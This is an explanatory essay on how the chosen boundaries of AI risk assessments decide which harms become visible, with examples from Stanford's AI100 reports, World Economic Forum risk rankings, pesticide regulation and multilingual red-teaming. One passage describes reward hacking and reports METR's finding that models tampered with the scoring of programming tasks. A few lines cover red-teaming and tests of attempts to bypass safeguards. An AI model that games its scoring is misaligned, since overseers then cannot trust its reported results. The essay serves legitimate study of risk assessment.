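# How the chosen boundaries of AI risk assessments decide which risks become visible

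## What the boundary of a risk assessment is

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of what harm artificial intelligence could do and how likely and serious that harm would be. Governments, universities and AI companies have produced many since 2015. Some cover a single city or country, some an industry such as banking, and others a single model shortly before its developer releases it. Each has a boundary, or scope, that limits what the assessors examine. They may state this boundary explicitly, or it may follow from their method, as when a test can detect only one kind of damage. The assessors do not look for harm outside the boundary, even though it can be just as real.

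The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment. A risk combines a hazard with judgements of how likely it is to become reality and how severe the result would be. If a hospital's chatbot sometimes misstates the dose of a drug, that is a hazard. The risk depends on how often this happens, which drug is involved, and whether a pharmacist checks the answer before a patient takes the drug. A risk assessment systematically identifies, evaluates and reports such risks. It is one part of risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all the risks it faces.

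In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski describes the most formal version of risk assessment, in which a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable loss it would cause. The total for a list of hazards is then p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ and so on, where p is the probability of each hazard and L is the loss from it. The boundary determines which hazards are on the list, how many years p covers, and whose losses count toward L. Adding the terms also assumes that the hazards act separately, so the total is too low when two hazards do more damage together than they would apart.

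### The choices that make up a boundary

The unit of analysis is the thing whose risk the assessors judge, which may be one model, one product, one sector or a whole society. The unit is the model, for instance, in work by Britain's AI Security Institute on arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause large-scale harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues instead for a "sociotechnical" unit that also includes the people, organisations and working routines around the model.

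The place and sector an assessment covers tend to depend on who commissions it and what powers they hold. Place and sector also affect what expertise the assessment draws on. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Kaminski remarked that much of its success would depend on which regulators ended up in charge, since an office used to supervising data processing knows different things from one used to approving elevators. The time horizon, or how far into the future an assessment extends, also matters. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, observed that well-defined, short-term risks get more attention than vague, distant ones.

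Two assessors of the same AI system can disagree on whether to judge its use or its capability. A use-based assessment starts from what people do with AI and where they deploy it. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) defend this approach in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. Older AI models did one job each, such as deciding on a loan, so governing the model also meant governing the job. This is no longer true of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The same rate of false statements matters little in a summary of a film review but a good deal in a summary of a legal contract. The researchers therefore separate the use case (such as hiring) from the specific use (analysing videos of job interviews) and the context (whether the analysis leaves the company). They treat the data, the model and the prompt as further sources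 of risk.

A capability-based assessment starts from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, supporters of this approach believe that acting when a developer trains or releases a model can reduce the risk from all its later uses, especially misuse.

Assessors also choose whether to assess a system while its developer is still gathering data, just before its release, or afterwards. Two American bills that Kaminski examined, the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and one from Washington State, largely lacked measures for after release, whereas the voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST covers a system's whole life.

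The boundary also includes a severity floor, which is the minimum harm, in deaths or money, that assessors count. With a floor of 1,000 deaths per event, they leave out an accident that kills 900 people. They also leave out a product that kills three people a day, although it kills more than 1,000 in a year.

### Four ways to lose sight of a harm

The plainest way to set a boundary is to state what the assessment excludes. Kaminski takes an example from the legal scholar Daniel Farber, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it regarded the risk as impossible to quantify. Readers can dispute that decision, but they at least know that the risk was left out.

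There is no such warning when a risk is split across several assessments. If forty factories each apply for a permit to discharge a little waste into the same river, an honest assessment of each one can find an insignificant effect even though the combined waste kills the fish. In environmental impact assessment, which many governments require before they approve a large project, these combined effects are called "cumulative effects". Assessors decide which effects, places and years to study in an early step called "scoping". Much of the argument over a project takes place at that step, because an effect left out then is seldom added back later.

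The effects in the river simply add up, but in other cases effects interact, and then even a fair assessment of every part misses what the parts do together. Jasanoff points out that tests of chemical toxicity have become steadily more refined but still assume that people meet one chemical at a time, so no number of them will show what mixtures do. Khlaaf finds the same weakness in Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a hardware engineering technique that examines how each part of a machine might fail. It does not account for failures that emerge only from the system as a whole. On a larger scale, after Hurricane Katrina the authorities concentrated on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay attributes the nearly 1,400 deaths to a combination of the storm, the levee, run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure,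 most of which a better levee does not fix.

A harm can also lie well inside the stated boundary and go unexamined because nobody has a measure for it or a duty to look. Testers can count crashes and wrong doses but have no unit for a loss of dignity or autonomy, so its L in the sum above stays blank and easily ends up counting as zero. AI rules generally make developers and deployers responsible for what they each build or run. Risks that arise between several companies' products then fall outside any one company's purview, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes. In the chemical industry, Jasanoff recounts, regulators had seen no need for information on the long-term effects of many hazardous substances, and they discovered how little they had only after disasters with dioxin, PCBs and methyl isocyanate.

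### Framing, and what the word "risk" brings with it

Jasanoff's field, science and technology studies, examines how societies produce and use expert knowledge, and it calls the drawing of boundaries "framing". Jasanoff argues that a policy will be flawed if its frame is too narrow, too broad or wrong. She says predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis suffer from "peripheral blindness", meaning that experts overstate what falls within their view and play down the rest, while their technical skill makes the analysis seem complete. Failure does not necessarily correct this. After a gas leak from a US-designed chemical plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, the industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, which fitted the existing frame, but developed no method for assessing what happens when companies move a technology between very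 different industrial cultures.

MacGillivray and Pidgeon raise the more radical question of whether describing an environmental problem as a risk, a "risk framing", closes off other descriptions of it and shuts the public out of the discussion. They draw on Andy Stirling and Brian Wynne, who have long criticised expert risk assessment.

Kaminski argues that lawmakers who regulate AI in the language of risk take on its "policy baggage". Courts usually understand a harm as something that has happened to somebody, whereas a risk lies in the future, belongs to a population, lends itself to measurement, and is something society accepts for the sake of a benefit. Lawmakers who think in terms of risk tend to assume that the technology will be used and needs fixing, so they stop considering early on whether to use it at all. They work with averages, historically those of adult white men, and overlook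 people far from the average. They also let policy choices pass as technical ones. For example, regulators who had to infer human cancer risk from animal studies settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how much caution to apply. Risk rules also seldom compensate anyone, and without lawsuits regulators lose one way of learning about injuries.

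She does not want to abandon risk regulation, and accepts that it may in many ways be a good enough fit for AI. Her evidence comes mostly from environmental and safety law, and several of the AI laws she examined were still drafts or bills. This evidence gives good reason to expect that risk regulation will overlook certain harms, but it does not document that this has happened.

### Pesticides and honeybees

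A standard laboratory test of insecticides on bees measures acute toxicity, the dose that kills half of a group of adults within about two days. It doesn't measure whether the surviving bees can still find their way home. Later studies pointed to this kind of sublethal harm from neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that spread through a plant's sap. Milius, in *Science News*, reported signs that chronic, nonfatal exposure impairs learning and memory in honeybees, and a field study that found reduced reproduction in bumblebees.

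French beekeepers raised the alarm in 1994, the first year in which farmers sowed sunflower seed coated with the neonicotinoid Gaucho. *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* (Maxim and van der Sluijs, 2013), a case study for the European Environment Agency, describes what happened. Foraging bees failed to return, and others hovered disoriented in front of the hive. By the beekeepers' figures, affected apiaries lost 40 to 70% of their usual sunflower honey, compared with a normal variation of about 10%. Bayer, the manufacturer, ran trials in fields and under tents and reported no risk. But Bayer-funded scientists had set the detection limit for the active substance in plants at 10 parts per billion, and when the agriculture ministry commissioned public research, it told the scientists not to go below that limit. The oilseed growers' technical centre had already estimated that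 finding the substance in nectar required a limit of about 1.4 parts per billion. In 1999, a study with a more sensitive method measured 3.3 parts per billion in pollen and 1.9 in nectar.

France banned Gaucho on sunflowers that January, but the symptoms continued. This could have counted against the theory, or it could have meant that the assessment's boundary was still too narrow. Bees may have been collecting pollen from treated maize, untreated sunflowers may have been drawing up residues from earlier crops, or a second insecticide may have been at work. An assessment of one product on one crop could not settle any of these questions. In 2001 the ministry set up a committee to study several causes together. According to a University of Bergen timeline, the committee's 2003 report put the bees' predicted exposure far above the level at which no effect was expected. France extended the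 ban to maize in 2004, and the EU partially banned three neonicotinoids in 2013 (Greenpeace 2018).

The science stayed contested, and Bayer disputed the case study's analysis in a reply printed alongside it. Suryanarayanan and Kleinman's *Disappearing Bees and Reluctant Regulators* reports that several commercial beekeepers in the United States lost between 30 and 90% of their hives from the winter of 2004–2005 onwards, compared with roughly 15% in an ordinary bad year with parasitic mites. The Environmental Protection Agency nonetheless rejected calls to suspend the chemicals, relying on toxicity tests and on field studies that had found no effect at realistic doses. The French case is firm evidence that a method's limits can conceal exposure, but it does not establish how much of the bees' decline that exposure explains.

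### Why assessors draw narrow boundaries

A wide boundary has drawbacks too. The first is that evidence is hard to gather, because nobody can test a general-purpose model against every use people may find for it. Khlaaf calls the evaluation of such models "intractable" until someone defines their operating conditions. Engineers of self-driving cars define the conditions in which a car should behave properly as its "operational design domain", and Khlaaf would extend the practice to AI in general. A boundary can be narrow in one respect and wide in another, since Khlaaf would limit the conditions an assessment covers but also wants assessors to look beyond a system's individual parts.

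Expertise is also scattered. Piorkowski and colleagues doubt that any one person in an organisation knows a whole AI system, and propose that the people most familiar with each part assess it while they still have the knowledge. Legal authority sets a harder limit. A banking supervisor who discovers a danger in hospitals cannot order a hospital to do anything. Although the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay insists on whole systems, even it recommends that companies deploying AI assess their own use cases and not systemic risks.

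An assessment also has to be finished before the decision it is meant to inform. Environmental impact assessment was intended to inform society's choices in advance, but according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it has rarely succeeded and has often retreated to more manageable questions or turned into procedure. Assessors might have come closer to that goal if they had promised less. A narrow boundary is easiest to defend when the assessors state where their work stops and someone else is responsible for continuing from there.

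### Judging a boundary afterwards

To compare assessments fairly, we can ask where each boundary lay, what fell outside it, whether the omitted harm later appeared, and whether anyone working with a different boundary identified that harm at the time.

The fourth question is the main protection against hindsight. Every assessment omits many things, so anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find documents that don't mention it. The omission is evidence of a poorly chosen boundary only if the knowledge was available at the time. In France it was, because the beekeepers had reported the symptoms and the oilseed centre had its estimate when the ministry set the limit at 10. If nobody had suspected a problem, a wider boundary might have made the document longer without revealing the risk. Counting only the warnings that came true is just as misleading as faulting a boundary for leaving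 out what nobody knew.

Leaving a harm out also differs from denying it. When Bayer launched Gaucho, it took the view that the coated seed posed no risk to bees, a denial that evidence could refute. A researcher who found no residues using a method with a detection limit of 10 parts per billion had shown only that any residue was below that limit. Many assessments mention a harm only in passing, which gives nobody anything to act on. For the purpose of comparing assessments, a harm is visible when the assessors name it and also give evidence, a level of risk or a responsible owner.

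## Assessments of one place, from Stanford's 2016 study to regional testing

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), one of the first large assessments of AI's effects on society, covers a single kind of place, a typical North American city, over the fifteen years to 2030. It was the first review from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which a new panel of experts reviews the field every five years. The report's seventeen authors came from universities and companies, and included scholars of law and economics as well as AI researchers.

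According to the preface, the standing committee that oversees the project wrote the panel's instructions in 2015. It considered a survey of AI's subfields, a study of one technology such as machine learning or natural language processing, and a study of particular applications such as healthcare. It chose everyday life in 2030 instead, because it expected AI's uses to affect one another and the rest of society. The committee first narrowed this theme to large urban areas, where most people live, and then to North America, because cities vary greatly around the world and a first panel had limited capacity. It still expected the findings to have "broader global relevance" and planned to widen later studies.

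The panel also narrowed its scope to the eight domains where it thought AI was having, or would have, the greatest impact: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. The committee had wanted to keep AI's effects together, but the panel described most of them one domain at a time.

Military uses fell outside "as one consequence" of the focus on North American cities. The committee added that it did not mean to minimise the subject, and mentioned "potentially destabilizing developments". Readers therefore knew about the gap, but a passing mention did not make military AI a visible harm. It was the continent that pushed it out, more than the city. A panel asked to study Aleppo in 2015 could hardly have left out war. (The EU later excluded military AI from its AI Act for a different reason, which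 had to do with the powers of its member states.)

### Why the panel saw no imminent threat

The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It argued that nobody had built a machine with its own long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future. It saw no sign of a "general purpose" AI. The systems it knew of were specialised, and each application took years of research and careful construction. In the overview, it also dismissed a race of superhuman robots as probably not even possible.

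The city had little to do with this finding, because whether a general-purpose system exists is a question about the technology. A panel studying Lagos or the whole world would have reached the same answer. The finding was also accurate in 2016. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go, had learned from expert games and then from playing itself, and it could play only Go. The panel expected deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, to run into "inevitable limitations", after which some older techniques would return.

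The study's division into eight domains makes sense if AI is a collection of specialised tools, which can be sorted by where people use them. The panel found different obstacles in different areas: building reliable hardware in transport, cooperating smoothly with human experts in healthcare and education, and gaining public trust in policing. But the division left no natural place for a system used in all eight domains at once, or for a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they depend on the same component. The division came from the panel's view of AI and made that view harder to question.

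The committee rejected the option of studying a single technology, which would have cut across the domains. A panel on natural language processing would have been closer to the work that led to today's chatbots. It could not have foreseen the particular route, because researchers did not publish the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, until 2017.

The words "imminent" and "near future" also limit the finding to a much shorter period than the fifteen years the panel was studying, but a reader could easily take the reassurance to extend to 2030.

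### What other assessors saw at the time

A month later, in October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, wrote the report, drawing on a series of public workshops. The council set its boundary around the nation and its government's responsibilities, so the report covered weapons. One of its 23 recommendations was a single government-wide policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. This made the government responsible for the risk and so made military AI visible in Washington, while the Stanford study had left it out.

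The council agreed with the panel about general AI. It accepted the view of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Widening the scope from a city to a country had brought in weapons but had not changed the conclusion about general AI. The two groups listened to many of the same kinds of experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the technology than two independent judgements would have been. But it is fairly good evidence that the Stanford study's geographic scope did not produce its finding.

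Other researchers had started from what AI systems could do. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An accompanying research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark covered whether a system meets its specification (verification), whether the specification is the right one (validity), how to protect the system from attacks (security), and whether people can still correct it once it is running (control). The agenda also considered what would change if AI became far more capable. Eric Horvitz, who had initiated AI100 and sat on its standing committee, signed the letter, so this approach was available to the people who set the Stanford study's boundary.

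*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, came out in June 2016, three months before the Stanford study. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase because its goal covers only dirt. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may find a way to avoid seeing mess instead of cleaning it up, which is known as reward hacking. It may need more human feedback than anyone has time to give. It may also try something dangerous while learning, or apply habits learned in one building to another where they do harm.

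"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not predict chatbots, but it defined its problems by how a system learns rather than by the job it does, so they still applied when similar training methods produced general-purpose models. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models sometimes tampered with the scoring of a programming task instead of solving it. This is an example of reward hacking, which the paper had illustrated with a cleaning robot nine years earlier.

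Amodei and his co-authors also drew a boundary, acknowledging concerns such as privacy, fairness and economic effects but setting them aside. The Stanford panel handled these better. It warned that predictive policing could put innocent people under unjustified surveillance and build human bias into a system. It observed that people who trust a semi-autonomous car will probably pay less attention to the road, and so be least reliable when they are most needed. It also asked who would gain from AI-produced wealth and who would lose their livelihood. An assessor who starts with a learning algorithm may never reach these questions, which come up quickly for one who starts with the residents of a city.

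### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The second AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in 2021. The report replaced the 2016 study's city and eight domains with twelve standing questions, which later panels would also answer, and two questions that came out of workshops. One standing question is about the prospects for more general AI, and another is about the most pressing dangers. The dangers the panel discussed included discrimination, disinformation as a threat to democracy, and too much faith in technical fixes for social problems.

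A standing question at least obliges each panel to reconsider something its predecessor ruled out, but it doesn't ensure a good answer. The 2021 panel had no geographical limit, had general AI on its list, and wrote a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could already do many different tasks. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk on the third report, says that report examines why "the field's own insiders" underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. (HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI, which runs the project.) Much of the 2016 panel's misjudgement therefore remained after the boundary was gone. This is the strongest reason for thinking that the misjudgement had more to do with the panel's view of the technology than with its boundary.

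The third panel reported in November 2026. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions, two of which concern subjects the first panel left out or dismissed: military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts", and some risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging.

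The first panel missed military AI and the risks that looked like science fiction for different reasons. It made no forecast about military AI because the committee had put the subject out of bounds. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers had already signed an open letter in July 2015 warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, who helped to organise the letter, sits on the 2026 panel. The harm has since appeared, and people working without that boundary had identified it at the time, so the omission counts against the boundary. The first panel did consider the risks that looked like science fiction, at least in their cinematic form, and judged them remote.

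Its forecasts inside the boundary have had mixed results so far, with about four years still to run. The panel expected self-driving vehicles to be common soon and cited a prediction that people would adopt them widely by 2020, which was far too early. By April 2025 Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go were giving tens of thousands of driverless rides a week, according to Campus Technology's *Stanford 2025 AI Index Reveals Surge in Adoption, Investment, and Global Impact* (2025). These services worked but made up a tiny share of the traffic in their cities. The panel was more guarded about healthcare. It said clinical tools had been slow to leave the laboratory but saw hopeful signs, and the US regulator approved 223 AI-enabled medical devices in 2023, according to Campus Technology. The panel was also cautious about home robots because it thought costly hardware would confine them to narrow jobs.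 It expected AI to replace tasks sooner than whole jobs in many fields.

The claim that has aged worst is that each application needs years of its own work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI models score between 60 and 90% in evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with the fifteen best models sometimes within three percentage points of each other. In 2016 these four fields would have needed separate research programmes, but a developer can now enter all of them with one model. The report still describes fields that demand high reliability as a great challenge, and a good test score does not show that a model can prepare a tax return that someone could safely sign.

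The panel was thus too optimistic about cars, the subject of its first domain chapter, and too pessimistic about a kind of system that had no chapter.

### Do places worry about the same risks?

The standing committee had assumed that much of what it learned about a North American city would hold elsewhere. One way to examine this is to compare the risks that the press covers in different countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did this in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* for the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They collected links to English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned any of 40 AI-related terms, and were able to download 31,252 of the articles. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported effects of AI, summarise the negative effects, and sort these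 into seven categories of risk. This left 12,385 articles, each of which could count under several categories.

Countries differed most in their coverage of social, economic and environmental harm, a single category that appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 37.3% of American ones, but only 28.9% of Indian and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of Israeli articles and 15.5% of Indian ones. Coverage of malicious use varied less, from 31.1% of articles in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too heavily, were the least covered in every country, appearing in 9.3% of articles overall.

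The researchers found a statistically significant association with country for six of the seven categories, all except privacy and security. The results for misinformation (p = 0.026) and human–computer interaction (p = 0.04) are weak, because they would not remain significant after the usual correction for running seven tests on one set of data. GPT-4o was also least accurate at recognising human–computer interaction, with an F1 score of 0.76 against an average of 0.90. (The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect.) The evidence for the gaps on economic harm and discrimination is much stronger.

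Their meaning is less clear. News coverage measures attention, and editors may neglect a serious danger or dwell on a slight one. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East could explain why South African and Israeli outlets write more about discrimination, but they did not test this. They also limited their sample to English-language articles that were not behind a paywall, and 7,893 of the 12,385 were American. Indian news in Tamil or Hindi may raise quite different worries, which the sample would miss.

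The American articles also show that views differ within a single country. The researchers grouped US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from outlets on the right and 40.2% of those from the centre-right, a gap nearly as large as the one between Israel and South Africa. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 36.1% of articles on the right and 24.9% on the left. Within that category, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. An assessor who saw only the percentages would not know that the two sides were worried about different things. The figures for the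 right come from fewer than 500 articles.

A study's choice of categories can obscure a risk as much as its choice of countries. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had already studied 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period. They gave environmental risk its own category, which ranked last of six, behind even existential risk. In the six-country study, environmental risk shares a category with inequality and economic disruption, and that category is one of the two most heavily covered. A policymaker who read only the later study could conclude that the press was paying close attention to AI's environmental risks.

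The researchers offer news coverage as a supplement to expert assessment, which seems right. Journalists are independent of the companies and hear from people developers don't consult. In the 27-country study, the researchers cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which investigative reporting helped expose. An algorithm had helped label thousands of families as fraudsters.

### Testing models in more than one language

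Newspapers show what people worry about, but finding out whether a model behaves differently from one place to another requires testing it in those places. Developers have done much of their safety training and testing in English, and a safeguard that works in English may not work as well in a language that makes up much less of the model's training data.

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge for Asia. In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so its developers can learn from the failures. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries took part, most of them online, while 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology worked in person in Singapore. They tested four models (Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION) for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. Partner institutions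 in each country had helped decide in advance which stereotypes were harmful there.

The participants drew biased answers from the models in both English and the regional languages, but the models did worse in the regional languages. Gender stereotypes were among the most common biases. The results show that these failures exist and that testing only in English would have missed many of them. How often ordinary users would encounter them remains unknown, because the participants were trying to provoke failures.

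The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, its members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated a common set of tests, more than 6,000 prompts in all, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model both graded the answers.

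On the whole, the safeguards worked slightly less well outside English, though the gap depended on the language and the type of harm. They were weakest against deliberate attempts to circumvent them. The institutes also found that the automatic grader could not replace the human reviewers. This makes it harder to test in many languages, because automatic grading makes such testing affordable and qualified reviewers are hardest to find in the languages where models have had the least attention.

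A common set of prompts allows a fair comparison between languages, which was not possible in the Singapore challenge, but it also fixes the list of harms in advance. Testers can discover that a model refuses a dangerous request less reliably in Telugu than in English, but they won't discover a harm that matters to Telugu speakers if it is missing from the original list. The Singapore organisers could find such harms because they began with local judgements about what is harmful.

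India has drawn a similar conclusion about risk assessment as a whole. In November 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which call for an India-specific risk assessment framework based on real evidence of harm there. The argument for such a framework is much like the AI100 committee's reason for narrowing its study: conditions vary too much for one description to fit everywhere. A framework written abroad may give little weight to caste, or to what happens when millions of people use an AI system on shared phones or in languages its developer barely tested.

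Local assessment has drawbacks. Indians mostly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so a flaw in one of them will affect people in other countries too. If every government assesses those models separately, they will duplicate much of the work, and small countries may not be able to do it at all. Insisting on local evidence can also delay action on harms that have so far appeared only elsewhere. The Indian guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to supply the evidence. How much of the country it covers will depend on whether people can report in their own languages and whether they know an AI system was involved.

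## How the time horizon changes the ranking of AI risk

*The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) ranks 33 global risks over several periods, based on a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities, civil society and international organisations. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. It ranks 8th among risks for 2026 alone.

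Respondents see AI as one of the world's leading dangers over the next ten years, but they put it below inflation and labour shortages over the next two years. AI ranks higher for 2026 alone than over two years because the Forum asked a different question about 2026.

### Two questions, three rankings

For the two-year and ten-year rankings, the Forum asked respondents to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, and averaged the scores. For the 2026 ranking, it asked them to choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale", and counted the choices. About fifty respondents (4%) chose AI.

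A vote and an average can rank the same risk differently when respondents are divided. Suppose four people in a hundred give AI a 7 and the other ninety-six give it a 3. The average is 3.16, which could leave AI far down the list. But if those four also name AI as the most likely crisis, it gets 4%, which is fairly high in a vote where most risks get 1 or 2%. The vote also measures likelihood, while the scores measure severity. The fall from 8th to 30th therefore doesn't mean that respondents expect AI to be safer in 2027 than in 2026. Even the 8th place could change with a small shift in votes, because only two percentage points separate it from 17th.

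The two-year and ten-year rankings can be fairly compared because they use the same question and scale, but a ranking gives only the order of the risks, not how severe they are. AI climbs 25 places, one more than biodiversity loss, yet the average severity of biodiversity loss increases more. AI also gains places because other risks fall. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which covers sanctions and tariffs, drops from 1st to 19th. The phrase "likely impact" also leaves it unclear whether respondents should score only how bad an event would be or also consider how likely it is to happen.

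The categories also overlap. The Forum suggests that respondents either consider AI's dangers distant or count them under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Misinformation ranks 2nd over two years and "cyber insecurity" 6th. In the previous year's survey, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* (2025), respondents named AI as a leading influence on false video, images, voice and text. Some of AI's short-term harm is therefore probably counted under other risks. But this can't easily explain AI's climb, because misinformation and cyber insecurity are also on the ten-year list, at 4th and 8th.

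In response to a separate question, respondents were also more pessimistic about technology over the longer term. In the World Economic Forum's chapter *Global Risks 2026-2036* (2026), 32% expected a calm or stable outlook for technology over two years, but only 18% did over ten.

### What a survey of worries can show

The survey measures what a particular group worries about. The Forum recruits respondents from its own networks. Of these, 38% work in business, 37% live in Europe and 6% live in sub-Saharan Africa. Few can be specialists in all 33 subjects. Their answers are good evidence of where influential people direct their attention, which affects budgets and laws, but don't reveal much about how dangerous AI is. The Forum says that the report offers no predictions.

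A different group can rank AI very differently over the same period. The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies which five risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in Germany and Kuwait, second in Ghana and third in Indonesia. A two-year horizon therefore does not by itself put AI at the bottom of the ranking. These leaders chose from a list, as respondents did in the question about 2026, and considered one country, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the question and how much from the people who answered it.

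The two earlier editions show a similar gap between the time horizons. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) was the first edition to separate AI from other "frontier technologies" such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

| Edition | AI in the year of publication | AI over two years | AI over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | no comparable entry | 29th of 34 | 6th |
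| 2025 | outside the top ten | 31st of 33 | 6th |
| 2026 | 8th of 33 | 30th of 33 | 5th |

The 2024 edition has no comparable entry because the Forum used a separate list of 20 risks for that question and let respondents choose up to five. AI appeared on this list only as "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which 53% selected. By 2026 the Forum had changed both the list and the number of choices, so the drop from 53% to that year's 4% does not show that concern about AI collapsed.

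The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2034* (2024) attributed AI's climb to fears of systemic or even existential harm as the technology spreads through economies and politics. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025) warned against complacency after AI slipped two places in the two-year ranking despite a year of mass adoption. If respondents in 2023 believed that serious harm was coming within ten years, some of it should have moved closer by 2025, yet the two-year ranking has hardly changed. Two years is a short time for such a shift to appear, but the pattern could also mean that people keep placing AI's worst effects in the next decade, no matter when they are asked.

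### How the order can reverse

Respondents can rank a risk 30th over one period and 5th over another without being inconsistent. In an invented example, risks A and B would do equal damage. Risk A has a 0.1% chance of happening in the first year, and the chance doubles every year. Risk B has a 2% chance every year. The chance that a risk happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁ is its chance in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on.

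| Period | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3% | 4% |
| 5 years | 3% | 10% |
| 10 years | 72% | 18% |

Risk B is about thirteen times as likely as risk A over two years, but A is about four times as likely as B over ten years. Lengthening the time horizon reverses the ranking even though the risks themselves are unchanged. B still ranks first over five years, and the total probability of A overtakes that of B only in the eighth year.

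An asteroid strike is like B because its chance stays about the same from year to year. AI could be more like A if models keep improving and more people rely on them. But the table depends entirely on the assumption that the chance of A doubles, and nobody can look up the rate at which a real technology's risk grows.

### Deliberate misuse over five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers a period of five years, a third as long as the Stanford panel's. It includes only technologies that had at least been demonstrated or were plausible within those five years, and only cases in which someone used or compromised AI to undermine another's security. Dario Amodei, one of the 26 co-authors, had earlier co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt only with accidents.

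Brundage and colleagues argued from general properties of AI. Once trained, an AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person and repeat it as often as the available computers allow. This could change crimes such as spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Ordinary phishing reaches millions of people but fools few of them. Spear phishing works better, but it takes skilled labour, which limits how many people an attacker can target. If software does the research and writing, the attacker can send convincing messages to many more people. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats in this way, to introduce new ones such as imitating a person's voice, and to make attacks more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

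*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes scenarios that might occur within five years. In one, an AI system studies a security manager's online profile, finds an interest in model trains and sends an advertisement that leads to an infected brochure. In another, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a finance minister's face. The report stresses that these are not definitive forecasts and that some might prove impossible in that time.

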